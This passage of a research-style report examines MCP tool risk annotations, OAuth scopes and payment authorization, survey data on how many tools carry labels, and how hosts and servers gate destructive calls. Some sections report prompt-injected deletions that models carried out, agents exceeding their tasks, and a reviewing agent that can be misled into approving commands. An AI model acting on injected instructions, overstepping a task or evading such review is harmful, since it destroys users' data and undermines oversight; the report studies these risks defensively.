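3. The host requests a new token, and the authorization server asks the user to approve the extra access.
4. If the user agrees, the host repeats the call with the new token.

The third step caused trouble in practice. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by WunderGraph, a company that makes software for managing web services, describes a server that asked only for the scope each operation needed and a host that dropped its earlier scopes whenever it requested a new one. In the mail example, the host would lose `mail:read` when it gained `mail:delete`, then lose `mail:delete` on the next read, and so on without end. The November text recommended that servers repeat the scopes already granted. The July 2026 revision instead has hosts add the new scopes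 to the ones they requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this change to long tasks whose needs grow.

Some hosts have lacked the third step. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes having to log out and restart the consent process to add one scope.

A scope also stays valid after the user consents. In an example from the identity company WorkOS, a user grants `admin:write` when connecting a server, and three hours later the agent calls `delete_production_database`. The call proceeds because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. WorkOS points out that MCP's step-by-step consent deals with missing scopes and gives the server no standard way to make a person prove they are still present. The server can ask for confirmation during the call if the host relays such questions, but the answer comes through the host,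 so the server can't verify who gave it. An accurate `destructiveHint` would still let the host ask the user again.

### Public and private repositories on GitHub

Scopes can also be too coarse for a single tool. In *SEP-1862*, the contributor SamMorrowDrums (2025) describes this problem from work on GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can read a public GitHub repository, but reading a private one requires the `repo` scope.

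Suppose one tool, `read_file`, reads both public and private code, and the server attaches a single scope requirement to it. If the tool requires `repo`, a user who wants only public code has to give the agent access to private code as well. If the tool requires nothing, the server has no basis for requesting `repo` when the agent tries to open a private file. SamMorrowDrums concluded in November 2025 that the problem was "currently not solvable".

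`readOnlyHint` describes what this tool does, and it doesn't distinguish public from private repositories. It is true for both, because reading a file changes nothing. The `repo` scope limits what anything holding the token can do, and it covers writing as well as reading. A user who approves that scope for a read-only tool therefore also gives the token the power to change code.

The July 2026 revision allows a better design by letting a server work out the required scopes from a call's arguments. GitHub's server could let the agent read public files freely, but refuse a call for a private file and request the `repo` scope. The host could still determine which scopes a call needs only by trying it. SEP-1862 would let the host request annotations for a specific call beforehand, but leaves scope requirements to a possible later extension. The server code SamMorrowDrums proposed in March 2026,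 in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, doesn't derive scopes from arguments. It has the server declare scopes for each tool and checks them before the tool runs.

### Permission for one payment

Even a scope chosen call by call is just a name. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, note that scopes work for requests such as read access to a profile but can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their extension to OAuth, called Rich Authorization Requests, lets the host send a structured description of what it wants to do. Shortened, their payment example looks like this:

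```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}
```

The authorization server shows the user the payment details and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the server ties the token to those details and makes them available to the payment service, which checks the actual payment against them. If a prompt injection changed the payee after consent, the payment service would reject the payment, even if the model and the host had not blocked the change.

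The authorization server must also reject a request that contains an unknown type or field, whereas an MCP host can ignore an unknown field in a tool definition. The stricter rule makes sense for permissions because a server that ignored an unfamiliar spending limit would grant more than the user intended.

The table compares the three kinds of statement, including what happens when one is wrong.

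| | Risk label | OAuth scope | Rich Authorization Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | `destructiveHint: true` | `mail:delete` | Pay €123.50 to Merchant A |
| Who writes it | The tool's author | The service defines it; the host requests it | The service defines the format; the host fills it in |
| Who grants it | Nobody | The user or an administrator | The user or an administrator |
| Who enforces it | Nobody, though a host may act on it | The server | The authorization server and the service together |
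| If it is too loose | A harmful call may run without a prompt | Every call within the scope can run, including mistaken ones | A wrong amount or payee goes through if the user approved it |
| If it is too strict | The user gets an unnecessary prompt | The server refuses the call until the user grants more | The service refuses the call until the user grants more |

### What a common permission standard would need

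A standard for labels can consist of a few fields with agreed meanings. Permissions need agreement on more, including the names of actions and resources. Rich Authorization Requests provide common fields such as `actions`, `datatypes` and `identifier`, but each service decides which values are allowed and what they mean. For example, "write" may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore state that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. Since a host can't tell in general whether a permission it already holds covers the next call, a common standard would also need rules for when one permission includes another.

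*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from an IETF working group, fills part of this gap. It proposes that authorization servers publish the format of each type of request, and that a service refusing a call return the exact authorization it would accept. The host could pass that authorization along without understanding it, but still couldn't compare it with one it already has. In Zehavi's example, a token that permits debits of up to $100 is enough for a debit of $80, but the two requests look different to the host, so it has to try the old token to find out whether it works.

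The standard would also have to connect a tool's arguments to the resources it touches. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), an OpenID Foundation draft, proposes adding this mapping to the tool definition. For a tool that copies a file, the mapping produces two checks, one for reading the source and one for writing to the destination. The MCP server, or a gateway in front of it, sends both checks to a separate service that applies the organization's rules, and runs the tool only if that service permits it. For autonomous agents, the check must include the agent's identity as well as the user's. A risk label doesn't need either identity, because `delete_mail` is destructive no matter who calls it.

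A tool's author can add a label in one line, but finer permissions require people outside MCP to change the authorization servers of each company whose data the agent uses, as well as the consent screens users see. MCP's Authorization Interest Group covers per-tool scopes and Rich Authorization Requests, but under its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, it can only discuss and support proposals, and the maintainers decide on them. Zehavi has reported that people working on fine-grained authorization for MCP are interested in the draft.

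Some limits would remain hard to enforce even then. In the earlier trip example, the user allowed €1,500 for a flight and a hotel together. The airline could enforce a limit on the fare, and the hotel could enforce one on the room, but neither sees the other's charge. To enforce the total, either the user would have to divide the budget in advance, or both companies would have to check with a shared service that tracks the combined spending.

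## How many tools carry labels?

A host can act on a label only if the server sends one, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge that many servers send none. In 2026, researchers counted annotations in several collections of MCP tools, and the share of tools without any ranged from 26 to 82 percent. The researchers looked at different servers, so all of these figures may be accurate.

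Trofimov and Novikov made the largest count, which covers remote servers. They took a snapshot of the official registry on July 27, 2026, and sent a `tools/list` request to each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of those tools, 26.0 percent had none of the four risk fields.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. The same registry had 7,258 active servers of this kind on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that ran had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no annotations. In an earlier test of 24 hand-picked servers, 16 ran, and 41.5 percent of their tools had no annotations.

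For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by popularity, measured in stars (users' bookmarks), and kept 100 after screening them by hand. Only 325 of the servers' 1,856 tools had annotations.

| Collection | Servers read | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
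| The same, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of local servers | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked reference and popular servers | 16 | 200 | 41.5% |
| Popular GitHub projects | 100 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

### Which servers a count includes

Neither study covers the whole registry. Trofimov and Novikov left out 9,454 servers with no remote address. Afsar left out remote servers and local ones that don't use npm, so the sample represents about 31 percent of the registry. That share is falling. Servers available only remotely grew from 42.6 to 49.7 percent of the registry between July 14 and August 22, 2026. If remote servers carry more labels than local ones, the registry-wide labeling rate will rise as the remote share grows, even if no author labels an existing tool.

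Developers of remote servers may have a stronger reason to label their tools, because OpenAI requires three of the four annotations for ChatGPT's apps, which connect to remote servers. This explanation is a guess, and neither study tested it.

In both studies, about half of the servers failed to respond. Leaving out a server that never starts does little harm, since no agent can call its tools. But 53 of Afsar's 400 servers stopped because they needed credentials, and some of those probably act on real accounts, where a label would matter most.

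Popularity has no clear effect on annotation coverage. Afsar concludes that hand-picking servers makes coverage look better, because reference servers tend to have annotations. But the popular projects that Shi and colleagues studied had the worst coverage of all. Part of the reason may be that some of these projects are older, since MCP had no annotations before March 2025 and a project can keep its stars without updating its tools. Shi and colleagues also collected their vulnerability reports in February 2026, so they may have read the tools several months before the other researchers did. Afsar's hand-picked figure comes from 16 servers, too few to generalize about well-known servers.

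The missing labels in the popular projects fit a wider pattern, in which developers seem to fill in what a tool needs to work and leave out most of the rest. All 1,856 tools had a name, a description and an input format, but only 234 described their output format, 160 had a display title and none had an icon. The count of 325 may overstate the number of risk labels, because Shi and colleagues counted any use of the annotations field, which can contain just a title.

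### Tools, servers or publishers

In Afsar's random sample, 194 of the servers that ran offered at least one tool. Of these, 72 labeled every tool and 122 (62.9 percent) labeled none. The share of tools without labels was slightly lower, at 58.8 percent, because servers with labels had more tools on average (about 16, against 13 for servers without).

Because servers label either all of their tools or none, the tool figure is less precise than a sample of 2,766 suggests. The sample contains only 194 independent observations, one per server. The usual margin of error for the share of servers is about seven percentage points either way. It is larger for the share of tools because a single server offered 300 of them. If that server's author had made the opposite choice about labels, the share of tools with labels would have moved by 11 points.

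Some servers are partly labeled, as MCP's own example server was until May 2026. Afsar's earlier, unreleased run found four among 214 servers. From the final sample, Afsar calculates with 95 percent confidence that partly labeled servers make up at most 1.53 percent of the population.

One publisher, Pipeworx, makes the choice of unit matter even more in the census of remote servers. Its 1,274 responding servers are about 7 percent of the servers in the registry snapshot and 26 percent of those that responded. They supplied 44,227 tools, or 45.0 percent of the total, and every one of those tools had all four fields set. Without Pipeworx, the share of tools with no annotations rises from 26.0 to 47.2 percent.

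Many of those 44,227 tools are copies. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists 48 tools on Pipeworx's Formula 1 server, but only four concern Formula 1. The other 44 come from the company's general research catalog and include tools for comparing archived web pages and answering factual questions. Some also appear in Glama's *Gmail* listing for Pipeworx's mail server. A census that counts tools server by server counts such a tool once for each server that lists it.

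Pipeworx probably added its labels in bulk. Glama's *Uk Ons*, an undated listing for a Pipeworx server that provides British statistics, shows several of the same general tools without labels. The listing for the mail server shows labels, but its older review text still describes them as missing. If Trofimov and Novikov had taken their snapshot before Pipeworx labeled any of its tools, and nothing else had differed, 71 percent of all tools would have had no annotations, rather than 26 percent.

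Counting publishers would remove this effect, because Pipeworx would count only once. *MCP Registry Census*, a public dataset, listed 15,709 publishers on August 28, 2026, and 14,063 of them had only one server. None of the studies reports labels by publisher, so the figure without Pipeworx is the best available guide to what remote server authors usually do. Together with Afsar's result, it suggests that roughly half of the registry's tools outside Pipeworx have no labels, and perhaps somewhat more among local servers.

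Even that estimate covers only part of what agents can use. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a collection of 1,328,233 tool definitions from 17 marketplaces, more than 13 times as many as the census recorded. The studies of labels also weight every tool equally, regardless of how often agents call it. A user's experience depends on the few servers they connect, and each of those probably labels either all of its tools or none.

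### Why only 3.1 percent of tools declare a destructive operation

The table shows how removing Pipeworx changes the other results of the census.

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one risk field | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four risk fields | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
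| `destructiveHint` set to true where it applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Only 3.1 percent of tools, or about 3,000, are marked in the `destructiveHint` field as tools that may destroy something. Although 65.8 percent of all tools set the field, it has no meaning on tools labeled read-only, which account for 52.8 of those percentage points. Most of the remaining 12.9 percent (the figures are rounded) set it to false.

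Even those 3,000 include many copies. Without Pipeworx, about 1,700 of 54,064 tools (3.2 percent) are marked destructive. Pipeworx accounts for the other 1,300 or so, close to one for each of its 1,274 servers. A likely candidate for the repeated tool is `forget`, which deletes a note the agent stored earlier. It appears in both the mail and the British statistics listings, and the mail listing marks it destructive. If `forget` is the repeated tool, about four in ten of the destructive tools in the census are the same function.

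The 3.1 percent of tools labeled destructive is not an estimate of how many tools can destroy data. A host that follows MCP's schema would treat between 29 and 37 percent of all tools as possibly destructive. The lower figure adds the 26.0 percent with no annotations, which a host should treat as destructive by default. The upper figure also includes the 8 percent that have some other risk field but no `destructiveHint`, since the default applies to any of those not labeled read-only. For tools from publishers other than Pipeworx, the share is at least half.

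Working from source code, Yao and colleagues classified 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21 percent, as destructive in the 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full. Their definition includes tools that send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and a developer could honestly label some of those as non-destructive under MCP's schema. The gap between 21 and 3.1 percent therefore doesn't measure how many labels are missing.

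Their November 2026 paper also has the newest figures on labels, though only for destructive tools. They estimate that 70 percent of these tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, while another 20 percent have the label alone. The 70 percent figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 88 percent. Still, it suggests that a host looking only for `destructiveHint: true` would miss most destructive tools.

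### Labels that nobody chose

All of these counts record only whether a field is present, so they can't show whether a person chose the value after thinking about the tool. Trofimov and Novikov explicitly avoid drawing conclusions about authors' intentions.

Some labels appear to come from templates, which is one reason for caution. In the census, 39.9 percent of tools were labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without Pipeworx, the share falls to 7.3 percent, which implies that about four in five Pipeworx tools have that combination. It suits the company's many lookup tools, but the mail listing also marks `gmail_send`, which sends email, as read-only and idempotent. Someone considering that tool on its own would probably not have chosen those values. The template does have exceptions, such as `forget`, so a person or a rule treated some tools differently.

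Software kits can fill in fields too. *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* shows that ToolUniverse, a kit from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false by default, the reverse of MCP's defaults. These values make sense for the database queries the kit was designed for, and developers can override them for particular types of tool. But if a developer adds a tool that changes data and forgets the override, the kit labels the tool read-only and non-destructive even though nobody decided that it was.

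Another kit, PraisonAI, infers the hints from words in the tool's name. It treats "set", "update" and "configure" as signs that a tool is idempotent, and "memory", "session", "config" and "local" as signs of a closed world. In an example from its documentation, the kit labels `session.create` closed-world. The host receives these guesses in the same form as labels chosen deliberately, although it could have made the same guesses from the name itself.

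Automatic labels can still reflect a decision. Most of StackOne's do, because they follow from the effects declared for each action. Varied labels within a server are some evidence that they reflect what its tools do, and 76.7 percent of servers with more than one tool and at least one risk field use more than one combination of values. But that figure includes Pipeworx's servers, and a kit that infers labels from names also produces varied ones. Uniform labels are not necessarily careless, since a weather server with ten lookup tools should give all ten the same values.

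A project's public history can sometimes show whether someone reviewed a tool's labels or a template supplied them. For example, olaservo's proposal to label the tools on MCP's example server was open from January 24 to May 17, 2026, and went through nine commits. Anyone can look up who proposed those values and when. The tool definition that a host receives includes none of this history, so a reviewed value looks exactly like one from a template.

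## Do hosts act on the labels?

Most of the hosts that researchers have examined ignore destructive labels. Yao and colleagues found that setting `destructiveHint` to true changed nothing in 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits they studied. Their study also covers servers, because a server can ask for confirmation even if the host doesn't. In most combinations of host and server, neither asks, so the person gets no chance to stop a deletion.

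### Confirmation by the server

In MCP, a server can ask the user a question through the host, which is called elicitation. If the host can't relay questions, the server has to decide alone whether to carry out the call or refuse it, and the specification doesn't settle which it should do.

To measure how often servers confirm calls, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, made up of the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. They drew 366 of the tools that their search rules had flagged, and language models classified 269 of these as destructive. Their definition of "destructive" includes sending messages and moving money. The models also sorted the tools into five tiers by how the server confirms a call under its default settings. The table applies the tiers to `delete_mail`. The shares are estimates for all destructive tools, including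 those the search rules missed.

| Tier | Confirmation on the server | What happens when the agent calls `delete_mail` | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive label | The server deletes the message | 70% |
| T1 | None, but a destructive label | The server deletes the message, unless the host stops the call because of the label | 20% |
| T2 | One that the model can supply | The server deletes the message once the model adds `confirm: true` | 8.9% |
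| T3 | A question to the user, if the host can relay it | The server asks, or deletes without asking if it can't | 0.2% |
| T4 | A person's answer, without exception | The server asks, or refuses if it can't | 0.5% |

T0 and T1 together make up an estimated 90 percent of destructive tools, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 95 percent. The total is much more certain than the split between the two tiers. Two people independently checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models' tier on 58. They disagreed more often about what counts as destructive, and considered a few actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless.

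T2 looks like confirmation but doesn't require a person, because nothing makes the model check with the user before adding `confirm: true`. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the only model in the notes experiment that never carried out the injected deletion. When it deleted the note the user had named, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it. That was reasonable, since the user wanted the note deleted, but the flag added no human decision. With the other four models, most attempts at an injected deletion succeeded on the servers that used a flag.

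Few servers use elicitation. Yao and colleagues found references to it in 36 of the 1,000 repositories. In 19 of these, a total of 168 tools use it by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 38 of these tools don't run, 30 run anyway, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

Some server developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its developer notes.

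### What 41 hosts do by default

The study's hosts are 25 finished applications and 16 kits for building agents. The table shows what each does with an ordinary MCP call, in a fresh installation for applications and in the simplest documented use for kits.

| Default behavior | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before ordinary calls | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan, Kimi Code CLI |
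| Decides from the labels | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Has a language model decide | 1 | Qwen Code |
| Has no approval step | 32 | 16 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n and OpenHands, and all 16 kits |

An AI coding agent traced each host's code. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time. The researchers also ran seven hosts against a test server, and the approval behavior matched the findings from the code.

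Developers can change these defaults. Seven of the kits have an approval option that is off by default, five let developers insert their own check before a call, and four have neither. *Tool Approvals*, Vercel's documentation for its AI SDK kit, recommends the option for tools that modify data, spend money or send messages, but these tools run automatically by default. Some of the 16 applications also have narrower checks. For example, LobeHub asks about blacklisted shell commands and files containing credentials, but not about an ordinary delete call to a server the user has added.

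The seven hosts that ask for approval do so whether or not a tool is labeled destructive, and the 32 without an approval step ignore the label. VS Code skips the approval prompt for tools labeled read-only, but that label makes no difference in Cline.

Hosts could also use labels to explain a call. An approval prompt for `tidy_inbox` would be more useful if it showed that the tool's author had marked it destructive. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026 that no host showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by label. The closest equivalent they found in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of its users turn on.

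Support for elicitation is also patchy. By default, only six of the 32 hosts without an approval step show the user a server's questions. Some hosts that support elicitation let users turn the questions off. Codex, for example, has a setting that controls whether it shows the questions or rejects them automatically, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

### Codex CLI's rule

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, is the only host in the study with a fixed rule that uses the destructive label. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the rule amounts to four steps:

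1. If `destructiveHint` is explicitly true, ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if `readOnlyHint` is true, run the tool.
3. Otherwise, if `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` are both explicitly false, run the tool.
4. Otherwise, ask the user.

The three mail tools, with the full labels given earlier, come out as follows.

| Tool | Step that decides | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | 2: it is read-only | Runs | Asks |
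| `send_mail` | 4: it is non-destructive but open-world | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_mail` | 1: it is destructive | Asks | Asks |

For the earlier inbox job, Codex would show eight prompts if the tools had labels and 48 if they had none. Two of the eight would be for the replies, which trigger prompts because of `openWorldHint`.

The rule ignores the open-world label on `read_mail`, so text from strangers reaches the model without the user's approval. Codex requires approval only if the model then tries to send or delete something. The third step could also let Codex run, without approval, a tool that gives a colleague access to a company's internal files. The tool adds a permission, deletes nothing and stays inside the company, so its author could honestly label it non-destructive and closed-world.

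OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms the first step, that a tool labeled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labeled read-only. It describes the other prompts more loosely, saying they cover calls that "advertise side effects", so the account of unlabeled tools relies on Yao and colleagues' reading of the code.

Under a February 2026 code change, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*, Codex prompted for approval only if a tool was explicitly labeled destructive, or explicitly labeled both open-world and not read-only. An unlabeled `delete_mail` met neither condition, so it would have run without a prompt, contrary to MCP's defaults. The later version that Yao and colleagues read prompts for approval in this case.

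Users can choose stricter settings. *The Writes Mode* (2026), a blog post about Codex, describes an option added in July 2026 that skips the prompt only for read-only tools. The option also removes the choice to approve a tool for the rest of a session, so every deletion brings a new prompt. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, from the same blog, if a user sets `destructive_enabled` to false for a connected app, Codex won't run any of that app's tools labeled destructive.

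### Pairing servers with hosts

Server and host developers don't know which of their programs users will combine, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under both programs' default settings. If the host asks the user about that tool, a person sees the call. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the server's tier. T0, T1 and T2 tools run. If the host relays questions, a T3 tool asks the user; if not, it runs. A T4 tool refuses to run if it can't get an answer. The researchers weighted the pairs so that the sampled tools would represent the registry.

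One database server prompts the user through elicitation before deleting a database, but it goes ahead if the host can't relay the prompt. Cline and LibreChat don't relay these prompts by default and don't show their own, so with either host, the server would delete the database without the user seeing a prompt.

Of the pairs with the 25 applications, 60.7 percent had no approval step on either side. The host asked the user in 31.9 percent, and Qwen Code's language model decided in 3.9 percent. The server got an answer from the user in 2.9 percent and refused in 0.4 percent. Because 16 of the 25 applications never ask, the unapproved share would have been 64 percent, about three percentage points higher, if no server had asked or refused.

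The researchers then calculated what would happen in the 25 applications if either side changed its defaults. The last column covers tools that their search rules flagged but that turned out not to be destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
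| Every host asks unless the tool is labeled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

(The 0.7 percent is higher than the 0.4 percent above because it includes calls that the server refuses after the user has approved them in the host.)

Better support for elicitation would achieve little on its own, because most destructive tools never use it. If every server refused to act without an answer from the user, many tools would become unusable, since 18 of the 25 applications don't relay servers' questions by default. In Gemini CLI, for example, the user would approve a deletion in the host's own prompt, and the server would then refuse it because it can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only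 when nobody had been asked to approve the action.

The unapproved share falls most, from 60.7 to 5.4 percent, when hosts follow MCP's defaults, which treat an unlabeled tool as possibly destructive. The remaining pairs involve tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive but that the researchers judged destructive. Some of these labels may be false, but others are probably honest, since the researchers count sending a message as destructive and MCP's schema does not. Codex's additional check of `openWorldHint` would catch an honestly labeled `send_mail`. The 5.4 percent excludes destructive tools that the search rules missed. With those included, the figure for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6 percent.

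The drawback is that users would face a prompt in 82.6 percent of the pairs with harmless tools, up from 32.5 percent. This figure comes from 97 tools that the search rules flagged as destructive, so it doesn't measure how often prompts would interrupt ordinary lookups. Most of the increase is due to missing labels. If developers labeled those 97 tools accurately, hosts following the same rule could skip the prompts.

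### Closed-source hosts and a larger survey

Open-source hosts are not a representative sample of the hosts people use. Yao and colleagues also coded seven closed-source applications from their documentation: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop. Including them lowers the share of applications' pairs that run unapproved from 60.7 to 47.5 percent. If none of the seven applications' pairs ran unapproved, the share would be 60.7 × 25 ÷ 32 = 47.4 percent, so nearly all of their pairs must have some safeguard by default.

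Both figures weight every application equally, however many people use it. Claude Code and Cursor, both among the seven, make about two fifths of the calls in PostHog's tally, so the share of real calls that reach a host without an approval step may be well below 47.5 percent. But the study covers only default settings, and users can turn approval prompts off, which could raise that share.

Closed-source hosts can also treat the same label differently on different devices. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer's bug report on OpenAI's forum, describes a tool labeled destructive. On the web and on iPhones, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm the call, but on Android it blocks the call before it reaches the server.

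Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, surveyed many more applications in less detail. They searched GitHub for software that connects to MCP servers, dropped repositories with fewer than ten stars, and had a language model classify the controls in the remaining 1,723. Only 37.2 percent had an approval step that blocks a call until the user answers, while 77.2 percent had allow lists, which let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. But once a user has enabled `delete_mail`, an allow list lets every deletion through. One in five applications had neither control.

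The 37.2 percent measures something different from Yao and colleagues' 36 percent (nine of 25 applications, which have either a prompt or Qwen Code's classifier by default). Majeed and colleagues recorded whether the code contains an approval step at all, while Yao and colleagues recorded whether one is active by default. For the desktop assistant 5ire, for instance, Majeed and colleagues describe a prompt that lets the user always allow a tool, allow it once or never allow it, but Yao and colleagues list no approval step by default. Majeed and colleagues' larger survey also includes less popular projects, and 21.6 percent of its applications are tools for building or testing AI systems, whose users may have less need for a prompt.

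### How people respond to frequent prompts

An extra prompt protects users only if they read it, and several studies suggest that many stop reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had grown less cautious with use. They clicked past prompts they recognized, and when rushed they sometimes didn't check the request. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust in the agent.

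Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, which may overlap with the 80, the prompt hadn't told the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the paper analyzes only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval works without trouble.

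*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior among Codex users. When frustrated, they switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

Users who approve fewer actions individually can still oversee an agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. That can work when they notice a mistake in time to fix it, but interrupting an agent doesn't retract a message it has already sent.

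This evidence counts against hosts asking the user about every call, and it makes accurate read-only labels more useful. In the inbox job, a user who sees only the eight prompts about deletions and replies is more likely to notice a wrong deletion. None of these studies tested this directly, for example by comparing how many bad calls people catch with and without labels.

### The case for sandboxes instead

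Many developers of autonomous agents would rather limit what an agent can reach than ask a person to approve each step. A sandbox works when nobody is watching, doesn't depend on a tired user's judgment, and still limits the agent when a tool's author has mislabeled the tool. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox also cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

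In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. OpenAI instead sent them to a second agent, which considers what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do. It approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, the main agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

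The reviewing agent is less predictable than a sandbox. In tests with artificial cases, it caught 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3 percent of actions where an agent went too far on its own. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee. But a person who has already clicked through hundreds of approval prompts might do worse.

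Sandboxes are less useful for many MCP tools. If `delete_mail` runs on a mail provider's server, the deletion happens outside any sandbox on the user's computer. The sandbox can cut off the server, but then the agent can't read mail either. Agents can also do damage within their limits. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than the task required.

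In Codex, the labels help determine which calls get a second look. According to OpenAI, the reviewing agent sees an MCP call only if the call would otherwise have needed a person's approval, which depends on the tool's annotations or on the approval mode the user has set. Under the four-step rule, the reviewing agent sees `delete_mail` but not `read_mail`. Developers who never want to see a prompt therefore still depend on the labels, because a deletion tool labeled read-only and not marked destructive would run without review by a person or the reviewing agent.

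## Can a host believe what a server says about its own tools?

A host that skips the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only is trusting the tool's author, who wrote the label. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers' blog post on annotations, two people raised this problem while annotations were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

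As a compromise, the maintainers called every field a hint, required hosts to distrust hints by default, and left each host to decide how much weight to give them. In the current wording of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". In the protocol's documentation for the C# kit, which is closer to Hosmer's position, hosts must never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Read literally, this rule would stop a host from adding a prompt in response to an untrusted server marking a tool destructive.

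The rule doesn't define a trusted server. According to the maintainers, most hosts trust any server once it is installed, so they treat a company's internal server and one downloaded from a stranger the same way.

### Safe labels need trust, but warnings mostly don't

MCP's defaults strengthen the objection. A host that follows them already assumes the worst about an unlabeled tool, so only labels that mark a tool as safe can change what the host does, and a dishonest author would choose those labels. If the host knows nothing about the author, it can't rely on the safe labels, and warnings only repeat what it already assumes. The maintainers accept this for `readOnlyHint`, since skipping a prompt makes sense only if the host believes the hint.

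The best reply is that many hosts don't follow the defaults. Most of the 41 open-source hosts and kits that Yao and colleagues studied run an unlabeled tool without asking the user. In those hosts, labeling a tool safe changes nothing because it would have run anyway, but labeling it risky could make the host ask first.

| Label from an unknown server | Host that follows the defaults | Host that runs unlabeled tools |
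|---|---|---|
| Warning, such as `destructiveHint: true` | Changes nothing: the host asks anyway | Can add a prompt |
| Safe, such as `readOnlyHint: true` | Can remove a prompt, so the host needs to trust it | Changes nothing: the tool runs anyway |

Warnings are also easier to believe, because a tool's author gains little by falsely marking it destructive. The label only makes the tool more annoying to use.

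With the February 2026 version of Codex, for example, a warning label from an unknown server could have led a user to stop an unwanted deletion, even if Codex didn't trust the server.

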